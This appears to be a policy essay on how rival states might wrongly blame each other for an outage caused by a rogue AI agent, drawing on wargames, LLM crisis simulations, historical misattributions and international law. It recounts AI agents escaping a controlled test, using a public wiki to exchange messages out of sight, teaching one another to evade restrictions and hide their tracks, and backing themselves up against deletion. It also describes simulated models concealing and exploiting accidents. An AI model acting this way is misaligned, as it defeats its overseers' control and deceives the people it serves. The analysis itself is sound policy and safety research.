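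Even if sabotage worked, it would make AI failures much harder to interpret. Suppose the outage in B also cuts power to B's largest AI data centre. If A has a known policy of sabotaging such projects, B has an obvious explanation for the outage. Suppose the policy doubles B's prior odds in a crisis from 1:1 to 2:1. With the correct likelihood ratio of 2, the odds that A ordered the outage become 4:1, a probability of 0.80. That exceeds the original threshold of 0.75, so B strikes even though it has not misjudged how AI agents behave and does not fear a second blow.

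While Stuxnet was damaging Iran's centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or saboteurs at home, as Baliga and colleagues recount. A state that expects sabotage is likely to make the opposite mistake and blame a rival for a failure at home. If an AI system in B deletes its own training records or damages the data centre it runs in, B may suspect that A tampered with it, and the company responsible has a strong reason to encourage that suspicion. A would then face retaliation for something that no person or machine in A had done. A search of the records of A's companies would find nothing, but B would expect the same result if A were hiding a covert operation.

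Clearer warnings about which actions would bring sabotage don't remove this difficulty, because they don't help B tell whether a particular failure was sabotage. States could reduce the confusion by admitting each act of sabotage, so that rivals could treat unclaimed failures as accidents. But they would have to give up covert interference, the mildest form of sabotage in the proposal, and rivals would have to believe they had.

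## What exercises, experiments and real cases show

No two rival governments have yet had a crisis over an act like the outage in B, so the evidence on how they would behave is indirect. Officials have played out such a crisis in an exercise, and language models have played leaders in simulated crises. Other evidence comes from surveys, older disputes in which a government misread an attack, and a Chinese ministry's public comments on American AI agents that had taken over a foreign website.

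### Officials in State B's position

In spring 2025 RAND began running an exercise that put Americans in roughly B's position. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs. Between 11 and 14 people played members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser.

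In the first turn, the players faced a massive cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. The players discussed who might have done it and what to recommend to the president. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack for unknown reasons, and were spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories.

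The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they thought the United States would need China's cooperation at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. They saw these responses as mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation.

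If B strikes an innocent A while the agent is still running, B risks a needless war and loses the help of the only government that can order the company to open its records and shut down its computers.

But the players also feared further attacks, and said that uncertainty about what was coming would make them favour more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive. In the same way, fear of a second attack lowers B's threshold for striking.

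The players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would be worth taking whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Some of these steps could alarm a rival. A state about to go to war also protects its command networks, so if B did this, A's generals might think B was preparing for war. Cutting off a civilian data centre is less likely to give that impression.

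In the second turn, players in every run wanted to counterattack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can disable electronics over a wide area. But if the AI is running on computers in A, B can't use such a weapon against it without attacking A.

RAND designed the four facilitated discussions to find out what officials would want to know and have ready. They can't show how likely a real government is to blame the wrong party, and Smith and colleagues don't report how many players favoured each response. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials. Only the fourth group was made up entirely of officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts. RAND had invited many of the players because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it, so they probably thought of a rogue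 agent sooner than a real cabinet would.

The exercise also left out the hardest part of B's problem, which is that B may have to act while both explanations are still possible. Nobody played China, so nobody had to decide whether to believe a Chinese denial, and after a week of game time the organisers told the players what had happened. The players noticed this gap. They asked for a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was accidental or intentional, and for a back channel to China on rogue AI to be set up before any crisis.

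### Nuclear crises between language models

A simulation from King's College London includes accidents that only one side knows about. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

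When a player's action involved nuclear weapons, even just as a threat, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps more severe. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how high the player had rated the risk of miscalculation. Payne meant these accidents to represent miscommunication, technical failure or unauthorised action. The player learned that its action had changed, but the opponent saw only the more severe one.

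Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and changed 46 of about 650 moves. Opponents took them for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias". The prompts encouraged players to consider telling their opponents about an accident, but none did. Some considered how to exploit the misunderstanding. Gemini reasoned that its accident had probably made it look more willing to take risks than it was, and planned to use that reputation to secure its gains.

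Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what others do by their character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents also had good reason to suspect that any one surprise was intended rather than accidental. In 60% to 70% of cases at the middle and upper levels of escalation, Claude went further than it had announced, and Payne considers this a deliberate strategy.

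The players' silence also made sense under the rules. A player gained territory when its action was more severe than its opponent's, so an accident often helped the side that had it, and the program gave no reward for admitting one. State A has much more reason to admit an accident, because it gains nothing from the blackout and could suffer retaliation for it. But A would first have to find out what had happened, whereas Payne's players learned of their accidents immediately.

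In two games, both between GPT-5.2 and Gemini, an accident led to all-out nuclear war. In one, GPT-5.2 chose to give a final warning, the last step before general war, and the program raised its action by one step. In the other, GPT-5.2 was losing on turn 19 of 20. It chose several tactical nuclear strikes, "strictly limited to military targets", and the program raised them by three steps to an attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Only Gemini chose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

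These two games provide little evidence of how an opponent interprets an accident. GPT-5.2 had already brought both crises to the brink of all-out war, and each game ended on the turn its accident happened, so Gemini never responded. The evidence that players misread accidents comes from less severe ones.

The models are also poor substitutes for human leaders. None ever chose one of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing badly. Payne cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. The models' behavior also changed with the scenario. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline, and won six of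 eight when there was one, mostly by escalating much further. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to be confident of every finding, and developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

The simulations are more informative about AI advisers. If B's analysts asked one of these models what the outage meant, it might well attribute the outage to A's character and never suggest that something had gone wrong.

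### How people respond to cyberattacks and machines

People seem to be more restrained than the models, at least after cyberattacks. In a survey experiment published in 2019 by the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were considerably less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack on the United States than after other kinds of attack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. Kreps and Schneider compare this difference to a firebreak, the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading. This restraint should help A, since the outage is a cyberattack. But the respondents were members of the public, who didn't have to fear a second attack or decide how to respond.

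Schneider later worked with Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer on a wargame about cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which had 580 players. They reported in 2023 that players' fears about the vulnerability of their own systems gave them no immediate reason to use nuclear weapons first. This counts against Johnson's argument that an attack on command networks creates "use it or lose it" pressure. They found overconfidence more dangerous, because players who trusted their ability to hack the enemy's command systems planned more aggressive attacks on its nuclear forces. But vulnerability did encourage players to automate their weapons or delegate the authority to launch them, which would create more opportunities for an unordered act in the next crisis.

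An earlier RAND wargame, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, involved a fictional confrontation in East Asia between powers with large numbers of autonomous weapons. To show resolve, players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. The game is now mainly of historical interest, because its designers were concerned with machines that reacted too fast to a military threat and had no reason to imagine an agent that attacks a bystander to pass a test. But the players' use of autonomy as a signal is still relevant. If A had loosened the controls on its military AI to look resolute and then claimed an attack was an accident, B could fairly reply that A had chosen to run the risk.

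*Out of the Loop Again*, as Payne summarises it, found in survey experiments that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. But governments announce threats of this kind, and A announced nothing before the outage.

None of these studies asked people to judge an act by a rival's misaligned AI. RAND's 2025 exercise came closest, but its agents belonged to no particular country. A more direct test would describe the same blackout to several groups of officials and vary only A's explanation. One group would hear that A blamed a technical fault, another that A blamed an AI agent, and a third that A said nothing. Comparing their answers would show whether saying "our AI did it" helps or harms an innocent state.

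### Whether retaliation stays limited

Robert Wright, who writes the newsletter NonZero, and Shashank Joshi disagree about whether Americans would wrongly blame China for a blackout and about what would follow. In the path to war that Wright described in July 2026, influential hawks accuse China on circumstantial evidence. The president orders attacks on Chinese power grids in return, China retaliates, and both sides escalate to missiles and bombs. Wright doesn't expect this in the next year or two, but he argues that war between superpowers would be so destructive that even a small chance of it justifies a serious effort to prevent it.

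Joshi thinks a false accusation is unlikely, and adds that even after one, the evidence suggests that retaliation is usually limited and doesn't set off a spiral. Wright's path needs both a false accusation and an unrestrained response. If each had a probability of one in ten and the two were independent, one such attack in a hundred would lead to a spiral. The share would probably be higher, because the same conditions can make both more likely. A standoff makes B more suspicious and A more likely to hit back, and a leader who ignores intelligence officers may also be less careful about the size of the response.

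Wright's doubts are mostly about leaders. He cites a Wall Street Journal report from that month in which a senior official said that President Trump, who had bombed Iran for eleven days in a row, was in "revenge mode". He also thinks Americans underestimate the domestic pressure on Xi Jinping, who may sometimes feel he has to indulge nationalist opinion. In Wright's view, foreign policy experts have too much faith in leaders' rationality, though he bases this largely on two replies to a Twitter post.

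An earlier episode with the same president supports Joshi. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Trump told reporters he found it hard to believe the shooting was intentional and suggested a general or someone else had made a mistake, even though the head of Iran's Revolutionary Guards had called it a clear message to the United States. Trump called off an air strike that night, and American forces reportedly attacked Iranian military computers instead. It helped that the drone had no crew. In wargames by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, players escalated less over the loss of a drone than over the loss of a crewed aircraft.

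RAND's 2025 exercise is harder to reconcile with Joshi's view of retaliation, because its players said a Chinese attack would be an act of war. But the attack they were discussing had killed 26 people, and few if any known cyberattacks have killed that many. The players also only had to talk about using force. Joshi's generalisation therefore seems sound for the kind of cyberattack governments have already experienced, but much less certain for a blackout that kills many people during a standoff.

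Wright's scenario also differs from the outage in B because it begins with a person who misuses an AI. Investigators could look for that person, and finding them would clear China. Nobody ordered the outage in B, so a search for another culprit might find no one, leaving A's government as the main suspect.

### Whether wars begin by accident

Some historians doubt that wars ever start by accident. Geoffrey Blainey, who studied the wars since 1700 in *The Causes of War* (1973), concluded that leaders intend to fight, though they often don't intend the war to be as long or bloody as it becomes. Michael Howard wrote that he had yet to find an accidental war in the historical record. Marc Trachtenberg argued that the leaders of 1914 ordered mobilisation knowing that it meant war. He was disputing the older view of the First World War as the standard example of an accidental war, in which railway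 timetables and mobilisation plans seemed to have forced governments to fight.

This is a good argument against the idea that a malfunction could put two countries at war without their leaders choosing it. It is weaker against the danger of a false signal, because there B's leaders do choose to fight, but for a mistaken reason, as governments have done before.

In February 1898 an explosion sank the American battleship Maine in Havana harbour and killed more than 260 men. An American naval inquiry blamed a mine but couldn't determine who had laid it. Much of the press blamed Spain, which then ruled Cuba, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. A study led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded in 1976 that the likely cause was a fire in the ship's coal bunker.

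On 4 August 1964, an American commander in the Gulf of Tonkin reported that North Vietnamese boats were attacking his destroyers, two days after they had attacked one of them. Within hours he warned that many of the reports looked doubtful and suggested a full evaluation before any further action. President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night, and Congress soon gave him broad authority to use force. Historians now generally agree that the second attack never happened. The warning did not stop the strikes, even though it came beforehand and from the Americans' own commander, whereas State A's explanation would come from the suspected attacker and probably much later.

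The United States already had serious quarrels with Spain and North Vietnam and might have fought both without these incidents. That doesn't make A and B any safer, because they are also in a standoff when the power goes out.

Others point to wars that nearly happened. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes how, on 28 October 1962, an American radar station reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came into view, and the alarm ended only when nothing exploded. The episode could show that commanders check before they shoot, or that they were lucky. The historical record can't settle which, because nuclear crises are few and, as Payne points out, all of them ended without nuclear use.

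### China and the agents on a German wiki

Between May and June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI took over DseWiki, a German website that programmers could freely edit. According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), they were apparently working on a web research test, with internet access that was supposed to be controlled. They discovered that they could edit public wikis and used them to exchange thousands of messages and collaborate on the test. Stanciuc's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) reports that outsiders did not identify the agents until late August, by which time they had left more than 15,000 edits. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged what had happened and called it a misalignment incident.

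On 17 September China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both espionage and counter-espionage, published an article about the incident on the messaging app WeChat. Xinhua's *劫持”网站并偷建“地下论坛”，竟然是AI干的！* (2026), whose title means roughly "Hijacking a website and secretly building an 'underground forum': it was AI!", contains the Chinese text. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website* (2026) describes it in English.

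The ministry treated the incident as a safety failure. It described how agents had taught one another to cheat, get around restrictions and hide their tracks, and it warned that safeguards were falling behind the technology. It mentioned the United States only to identify OpenAI as American, and didn't mention the American government. It criticised OpenAI for having records of the agents' abnormal behaviour within weeks but not disclosing the details promptly, and blamed this for a similar incident on another foreign platform a few months later. The article ended with advice to users, such as limiting what agents may do and keeping records if one has to be stopped.

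The same ministry is willing to accuse Washington when it believes Washington is responsible. In October 2025 it accused the US National Security Agency of hacking China's National Time Service Center, so politeness alone doesn't explain its restraint over the wiki.

The agents' behaviour could have supported a more sinister interpretation. They used names such as "OpenAI researcher" and "OAI researcher No. 26", so anyone who found the wiki in June might have thought they were employees of an American company. When the site's administrators deleted pages, some agents posted warnings, others made backup copies, and others gave a new address to move to. The ministry itself called the wiki a "rendezvous point", a term that could also describe a place where spies meet. A Chinese counter-intelligence officer who found messages like these on a government server in Beijing would probably not have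 thought first of a failed test.

But by the time the ministry wrote its article, news reports had already identified the agents as OpenAI's and explained what they were doing. The victim was a small German website, and China had lost nothing. The article is good evidence that a rival's security service can accept an innocent explanation under those conditions, but much weaker evidence of what the ministry would say if agents had cut off power to a Chinese city and nobody had yet admitted to running them.

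Calling the incident a safety failure also suited China, because it made an American company look careless. Chinese state media had found a similar advantage in the Hugging Face intrusion. In the Global Times article *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model to analyse the attack after leading American models declined to help. The Chinese experts they consulted concluded that openness and cooperation would deal with AI risks better than restricting technology. In a military standoff, however, Beijing might find it more useful to present the same kind of incident as an American attack.

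## Why a denial is hard to believe and what makes it credible

Once the company in A finds its records, A's foreign minister can tell B that an AI agent cut the power and that nobody ordered it to. A guilty government would probably say the same, so the statement alone should hardly change B's mind.

In the crisis version of the worked example, B puts the odds that A ordered the outage at 6 to 1, a probability of 0.86. Suppose an innocent state always denies such an act, while a guilty one denies it 95% of the time and otherwise wants the credit, perhaps because it meant the attack as a threat. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95, which lowers the odds to 5.7 to 1 and the probability to 0.85. This is still above B's retaliation threshold of 0.75, so B strikes.

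Blaming an AI agent is no more convincing than a plain denial, and it may suit a guilty state better. B has already traced the intrusion to A, so A can no longer say that it came from somewhere else. But A can still say that its AI agent acted on its own. That fits everything B has found, and B's analysts have known since the summer of 2026 that this happens. The admission embarrasses A equally whether it is guilty or innocent, so A's willingness to make it doesn't show that A is innocent.

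A could instead open the company's records to B. Suppose an innocent state would do this with probability 0.6, and a guilty one with probability 0.1, because it would have to hide the order or forge the files. The likelihood ratio is then 1/6, which lowers the odds of guilt from 6 to 1 down to 1 to 1. The probability of guilt is now 0.50, and B waits. This assumes that B can check that the records are genuine. If B fears a second attack, its threshold for acting is also 0.50, so B would be undecided even after seeing the records.

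In this example, a guilty state refuses to open its records 90% of the time and an innocent state 40% of the time, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 2.25. It raises the odds that A is guilty to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 0.93. But an innocent state may have good reason to refuse. If the agent belongs to A's cyber command, its records may list every other foreign network it has entered. An innocent state that keeps its records closed for this reason looks more likely to be guilty than if B had never asked.

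The request does even more harm if B has reasoned well so far. With the correct odds of 2 to 1, B would have put the probability at 0.67 and waited. A refusal raises the odds to 4.5 to 1 and the probability to 0.82, so B strikes. B should therefore ask for something that an innocent cyber command could safely show.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than twenty others. The apologies began the next day. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000) lists three dated 8 May: a joint statement by the defence secretary and the head of the CIA that called the bombing an error, a letter from the secretary of state, and an apology from the ambassador. President Clinton apologised in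 public on 10 May. But some Western press accounts said that China's government held back news of the apologies until 11 May, while crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings, and its leader, Jiang Zemin, did not speak to Clinton until 14 May.

Thomas Pickering, an American under secretary of state, delivered the full explanation in Beijing on 16 June, almost six weeks after the bombing. According to the published text, *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999), the intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement headquarters about 300 metres away. An intelligence officer had its street address but not its coordinates, so he or she estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets. Soldiers use this method to navigate in the field. The databases that should have exposed the mistake still placed the embassy at its old address across the city. Another intelligence officer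 suspected the target was the wrong building, but after missed phone calls the warning never reached anyone senior.

China didn't believe that the attack on its embassy was a mistake. In *U.S.-led NATO's Attack on the Chinese Embassy* (2000), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs argues that the Americans must have known where the embassy was, that they updated their target databases frequently, and that it was "inconceivable" for the whole review process to have missed the error.

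This last argument works only if the checks were independent. Three independent checks that each miss one error in ten will all miss the same error only one time in a thousand. But Pickering said the databases had duplicated the same wrong address, and the American command in Europe had checked the target's coordinates only against data that already contained the mistake. Checks that rely on the same bad record fail together, so the chance that all three miss the error is closer to one in ten. A's account of the outage would invite the same objection. It might involve a mock company with a real company's name, a network that somebody forgot to close and a monitor that raised no alarm, and B's analysts could easily decide that was too many coincidences to believe.

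Pickering also rejected a theory that individuals inside the American government had plotted the bombing, and said that investigators had found no evidence of any "rogue element". He had good reason to deny it, because a government that can't control its own forces doesn't reassure other states. If a misaligned agent caused the outage, A would have to give B much the same explanation that Pickering rejected.

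The United States agreed in July to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families, and in December to pay $28 million for the building, while China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. In April 2000, the CIA announced that it had fired one employee and disciplined six others (Swan, *CIA-Embassy*, 2000). China still refused to accept the explanation. Its foreign ministry found it hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and that every level of review had failed (*Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results*, 2000).

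China had reasons for its suspicion. It had opposed the air campaign, and its state newspapers called the bombing a punishment for that. The bombs also hit exactly what the crew had aimed at, which made a mistake seem less likely. American officials added to the suspicion by first blaming outdated maps, and Pickering conceded that some early statements had been "confused and contradictory". In October 1999 the British newspaper The Observer and the Danish newspaper Politiken also reported that NATO had bombed the embassy deliberately, which American and British officials denied.

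Although China disbelieved the Americans, its response was limited. It suspended talks on military matters, weapons proliferation and human rights, and then negotiated over compensation. China could safely do little else because it had no particular reason to expect another bombing, whereas B might fear another attack.

### India's missile

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. The unarmed missile landed about 125 kilometres inside the country, where it damaged a wall and hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022).

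India said nothing for two days. Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022), citing unnamed sources, reports that Indian officers shut down the missile systems to prevent further launches but did not use the hotline between the two armies. Pakistan made the incident public on 10 March. The next day, India's defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and announced an inquiry (Kimball, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, 2022).

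Pakistan's Press Information Department, in *Indian Official Acceptance of Accidental Firing of Missile* (2022), called India's account of the accidental firing a "simplistic explanation". It asked why India had waited until Pakistan spoke first, and whether the armed forces or "some rogue elements" had been handling the missile. It also demanded a joint investigation. India investigated alone, and on 23 August it dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs rejected the result the next day in *Pakistan rejects India's purported closure of the incident* (2022), accusing India of using individual error to cover up systemic faults.

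India's explanation was no better received than the American one, but Pakistan mostly questioned India's competence, whereas China questioned whether there had been a mistake at all. Bloomberg's sources said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because a first assessment suggested something was wrong. If that is right, India had not yet explained anything when Pakistan decided not to strike.

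Pakistan had better evidence than India's word that the launch was an accident. A country that wanted to start a war would hardly begin with a single unarmed missile that hit no military target, and relations between the two countries were relatively calm at the time. Kimball also considers these circumstances significant. B has no such grounds for reassurance about the outage, because it did real damage during a standoff.

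In both cases the official explanation changed. American officials first blamed an old map and later a bad method of finding addresses, while India first blamed a malfunction and later careless officers. Liars and honest investigators both often revise their first account, so a revision can make even a true denial harder to believe. It would be better for A to announce at first only what it has checked, even if that is little more than "the agent was ours and we have stopped it".

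### What a guilty state would find dearer

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) is about leaders who want others to believe their threats and commitments. A wants B to believe something about the past, but it can use the same test. A measure helps to clear A only if taking it would hurt A more if A had ordered the outage than if it had not.

Compensation fails this test because it is a sunk cost. Paying $32.5 million would have cost the United States no more if it had bombed the embassy on purpose. A could make its payment more informative by depositing a much larger sum with a neutral country and getting the extra money back only if a joint inquiry finds no order for the action. This would resemble what Quek calls a reducible cost. A would expect to recover the money if it were innocent but would risk losing it if it had given the order. However, Quek's theory is about threats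 and promises, so nobody knows whether his encouraging results for small reducible costs would hold for an explanation.

Shutting down the agent is another sunk cost. It separates guilty states from innocent ones to some degree, because a guilty state would lose a weapon and an innocent one would lose a product it can no longer trust. But a model is a set of files, and B could not easily tell whether A had kept a copy. B learns more if A leaves the agent running, because an innocent government has strong reason to stop a program that attacks power grids, as India's officers stopped their other missiles. B can fairly be suspicious if A could stop the agent and doesn't.

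Punishing those responsible proves less than China implied by demanding it, since a guilty government can punish scapegoats. Swan quotes a lawyer for one of the reprimanded CIA employees, who said the agency had done so. Punishment is also risky for a guilty government, because people it punishes for following orders may reveal those orders.

India's account of the misfire was tested in the Delhi High Court, where the government had to defend itself after Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, one of the three dismissed officers, challenged his dismissal. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that the government's lawyer told the judges the misfire could have led to war. Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* reports that a year later the air force told the court that the missile's combat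 connectors had remained attached to a junction box. Sharma accused the air force of concealing facts, and the Pakistani analyst Atia Ali Kazmi quotes his complaint that colleagues had ignored safety warnings on their screens. But The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024) reports that Sharma, too, called the launch an accident.

Sharma had a strong motive to expose any order, but he alleged negligence instead. His allegation should count for more with Pakistan than the official inquiry does, although he made it far too late to matter in a crisis. A could produce similar evidence by dismissing the engineers who left the agent's network open, but only if people dismissed in A can safely sue and speak to reporters.

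Admitting inspectors best distinguishes a state that ordered the action from one that didn't, because inspectors might find the order. India's refusal of a joint inquiry shows why an innocent state may still keep inspectors out. Pakistan was asking to examine how India, its main rival, stores and launches missiles, and India would have wanted to keep that secret whatever had happened.

A could also accept limits on its later use of AI, such as a ban on agents that can reach foreign networks. A guilty state would be giving up a weapon it had found useful, unless it wanted only a single blackout. Most of A's sacrifice would come later, and Quek points out that a state may stop making sacrifices of this kind. A may therefore also need to make the limits harder to abandon, for example through a treaty that lets B's inspectors return.

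The simplest way for A to tie its hands is for its leader to announce publicly that nobody gave an order, and promise to resign if anyone proves otherwise. The pledge would do an innocent leader no harm, but a guilty one would have to rely on secrecy to avoid what Fearon calls audience costs, the penalties leaders face at home when they fail to keep their word. A leader who controls the press and the courts may have little to fear from these penalties. Even an honest leader might hesitate to make the pledge, because a general could have given an order without the leader's knowledge.

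### The excuse as cover

If B accepts the excuse, other governments may use it as cover for attacks they ordered. This would be a new form of *plausible deniability*, in which a government arranges an operation so that it can credibly deny involvement. A 1948 American directive told officials to plan covert operations so that, if anyone uncovered them, the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility".

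Governments have falsely claimed accidents to hide deliberate acts before. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960, the US government announced that a weather aircraft had gone astray after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen. Khrushchev then revealed that the pilot was alive and in Soviet custody. He also offered President Eisenhower a way to avoid blame by saying he was ready to believe that the president had not known about the flight. Eisenhower, who had approved it, took responsibility, and a summit in Paris collapsed within days.

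Deniable operations used to depend on human agents, mercenaries or allied militias, and an enemy could capture and question one of them, as the Soviet Union did with the U-2's pilot. An AI agent knows only what its operators tell it. A government could also stage an accident by giving an AI agent a nearly impossible exercise, naming the target after B's electricity company and leaving the internet connection open. Nobody would need to write an order to attack. B's inspectors would find the same careless test whether or not A had planned the attack, so they would have to ask who designed the exercise and why.

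Such tricks would weaken even the best evidence in the worked example. Suppose guilty states become good at preparing innocent-looking records and open them with probability 0.4 instead of 0.1. The likelihood ratio rises from 1/6 to 2/3. Open records then lower the odds of guilt only from 6 to 1 to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80, so B strikes. Each time a guilty state uses the excuse successfully, it becomes harder for an honest state to clear itself.

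Sometimes, though, a government accepts an excuse it doesn't believe. In the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) reviews *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson's book on why rivals keep each other's secrets. The review cites American intelligence memos from late 1951 and early 1952, which concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way between the United Nations forces and the Soviet Union. According to the CIA, as many as 30,000 Russians were involved. The United States could have embarrassed Moscow by publishing this, but it kept the secret for decades.

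Carson explains this as "tacit collusion" in *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), arguing that both governments wanted to keep the war limited. If the American public had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, it might have demanded a wider war. By hiding its pilots, Moscow also showed that it was willing to fight but wanted to avoid an open challenge. A leader can know about an attack without acknowledging it, but acknowledging it publicly creates pressure to respond.

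B's leaders could use the same method. They could tell the public that a computer fault had caused the blackout, settle with A in private and avoid calls for revenge. This would be harder than in Korea, because a blackout affects millions of people and private security firms might trace the intrusion themselves. Winter-Levy similarly points out that investigators outside government now expose many covert operations, and notes that Carson says little about cyberspace. The two sides in Korea also understood what they were hiding, because the Soviet leaders had sent the pilots and the Americans knew it, whereas A and B would be trying to hide an event that neither fully understands.

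A private denial is also less credible than a public pledge, because no audience at home will punish A's leader for lying about the order. B has to choose between a quiet settlement, which makes escalation less likely, and a public one, which tells it more about A. If B already finds A's account fairly convincing, the quiet settlement is probably better.

### Responsibility without intent

B can hold A responsible without deciding what A meant to do. The usual starting point for judging responsibility is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but lawyers generally think they reflect rules binding on all states. Under the articles, a state commits a wrongful act when it breaches an obligation through conduct that the law treats as its own. The articles contain no general requirement of intent,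 though a particular obligation may require it.

If A's cyber command ran the agent, Article 4 applies. It treats the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, as the state's own. Under Article 7, this remains true even when the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In 1929, for example, a claims commission held Mexico responsible after Mexican officers killed a French citizen, Jean-Baptiste Caire, who had refused to give them money. Article 7 was written with people in mind, so lawyers could dispute whether a program can disobey in the same sense. But they could reach the same result by treating the agent as equipment that the cyber command chose to use. The outage would then legally be A's act even though nobody in A had ordered it.

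A private laboratory's conduct is not normally attributed to the state. Article 5 makes an exception for a company that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only when it is exercising that authority. A firm that runs part of A's cyberdefence might qualify. Article 8 covers people or groups acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, which is hard to establish. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras, but it declined to treat their abuses as American acts because it had no proof that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. So a government contract or licence would not make a laboratory's mistakes acts of A. If the company was testing its agent for its own purposes, the outage is not an act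 of A under any of these four articles.

The case is harder if A hired the company to enter B's grid and the agent then cut the power by itself. The commission's commentary suggests asking whether the outage was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. A would say the outage went beyond the mission, and B would reply that a blackout is a foreseeable result of sending an agent into a power grid.

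Even if A didn't commit the act, it may have failed in its duty of *due diligence*, the duty to take reasonable care that people in its territory don't harm other states. The leading case began in 1946, when two British destroyers struck mines off the Albanian coast and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had given no warning.

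That judgment concerned what a state knowingly allows, and A didn't know about the agent. But once the company reports the intrusion, A knows, and a delay in stopping the agent or warning B could put A in the wrong. After the incidents of 2026, A would also struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an act. States disagree about how far this duty binds them in cyberspace. Several European governments regard it as law, while Britain and Israel have said that a specific rule is not yet established.

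None of this entitles B to bomb A. Without the approval of the UN Security Council, B may use force only in self-defence against an armed attack, and lawyers disagree about whether an armed attack can be unintended. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice counted it against the United States that nobody had shown that Iran aimed certain mines and a missile specifically at American ships. The Tallinn Manual, an unofficial study of the law on cyber operations, reports that most of its experts disagreed that intent matters. They concluded that when a state's spying unexpectedly does serious damage to another's infrastructure, only the scale and effects of the damage determine whether it is an armed attack. But they added that the victim could find it difficult to show that force was necessary. This would be very difficult for B if the agent has stopped and A is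 helping to restore the power.

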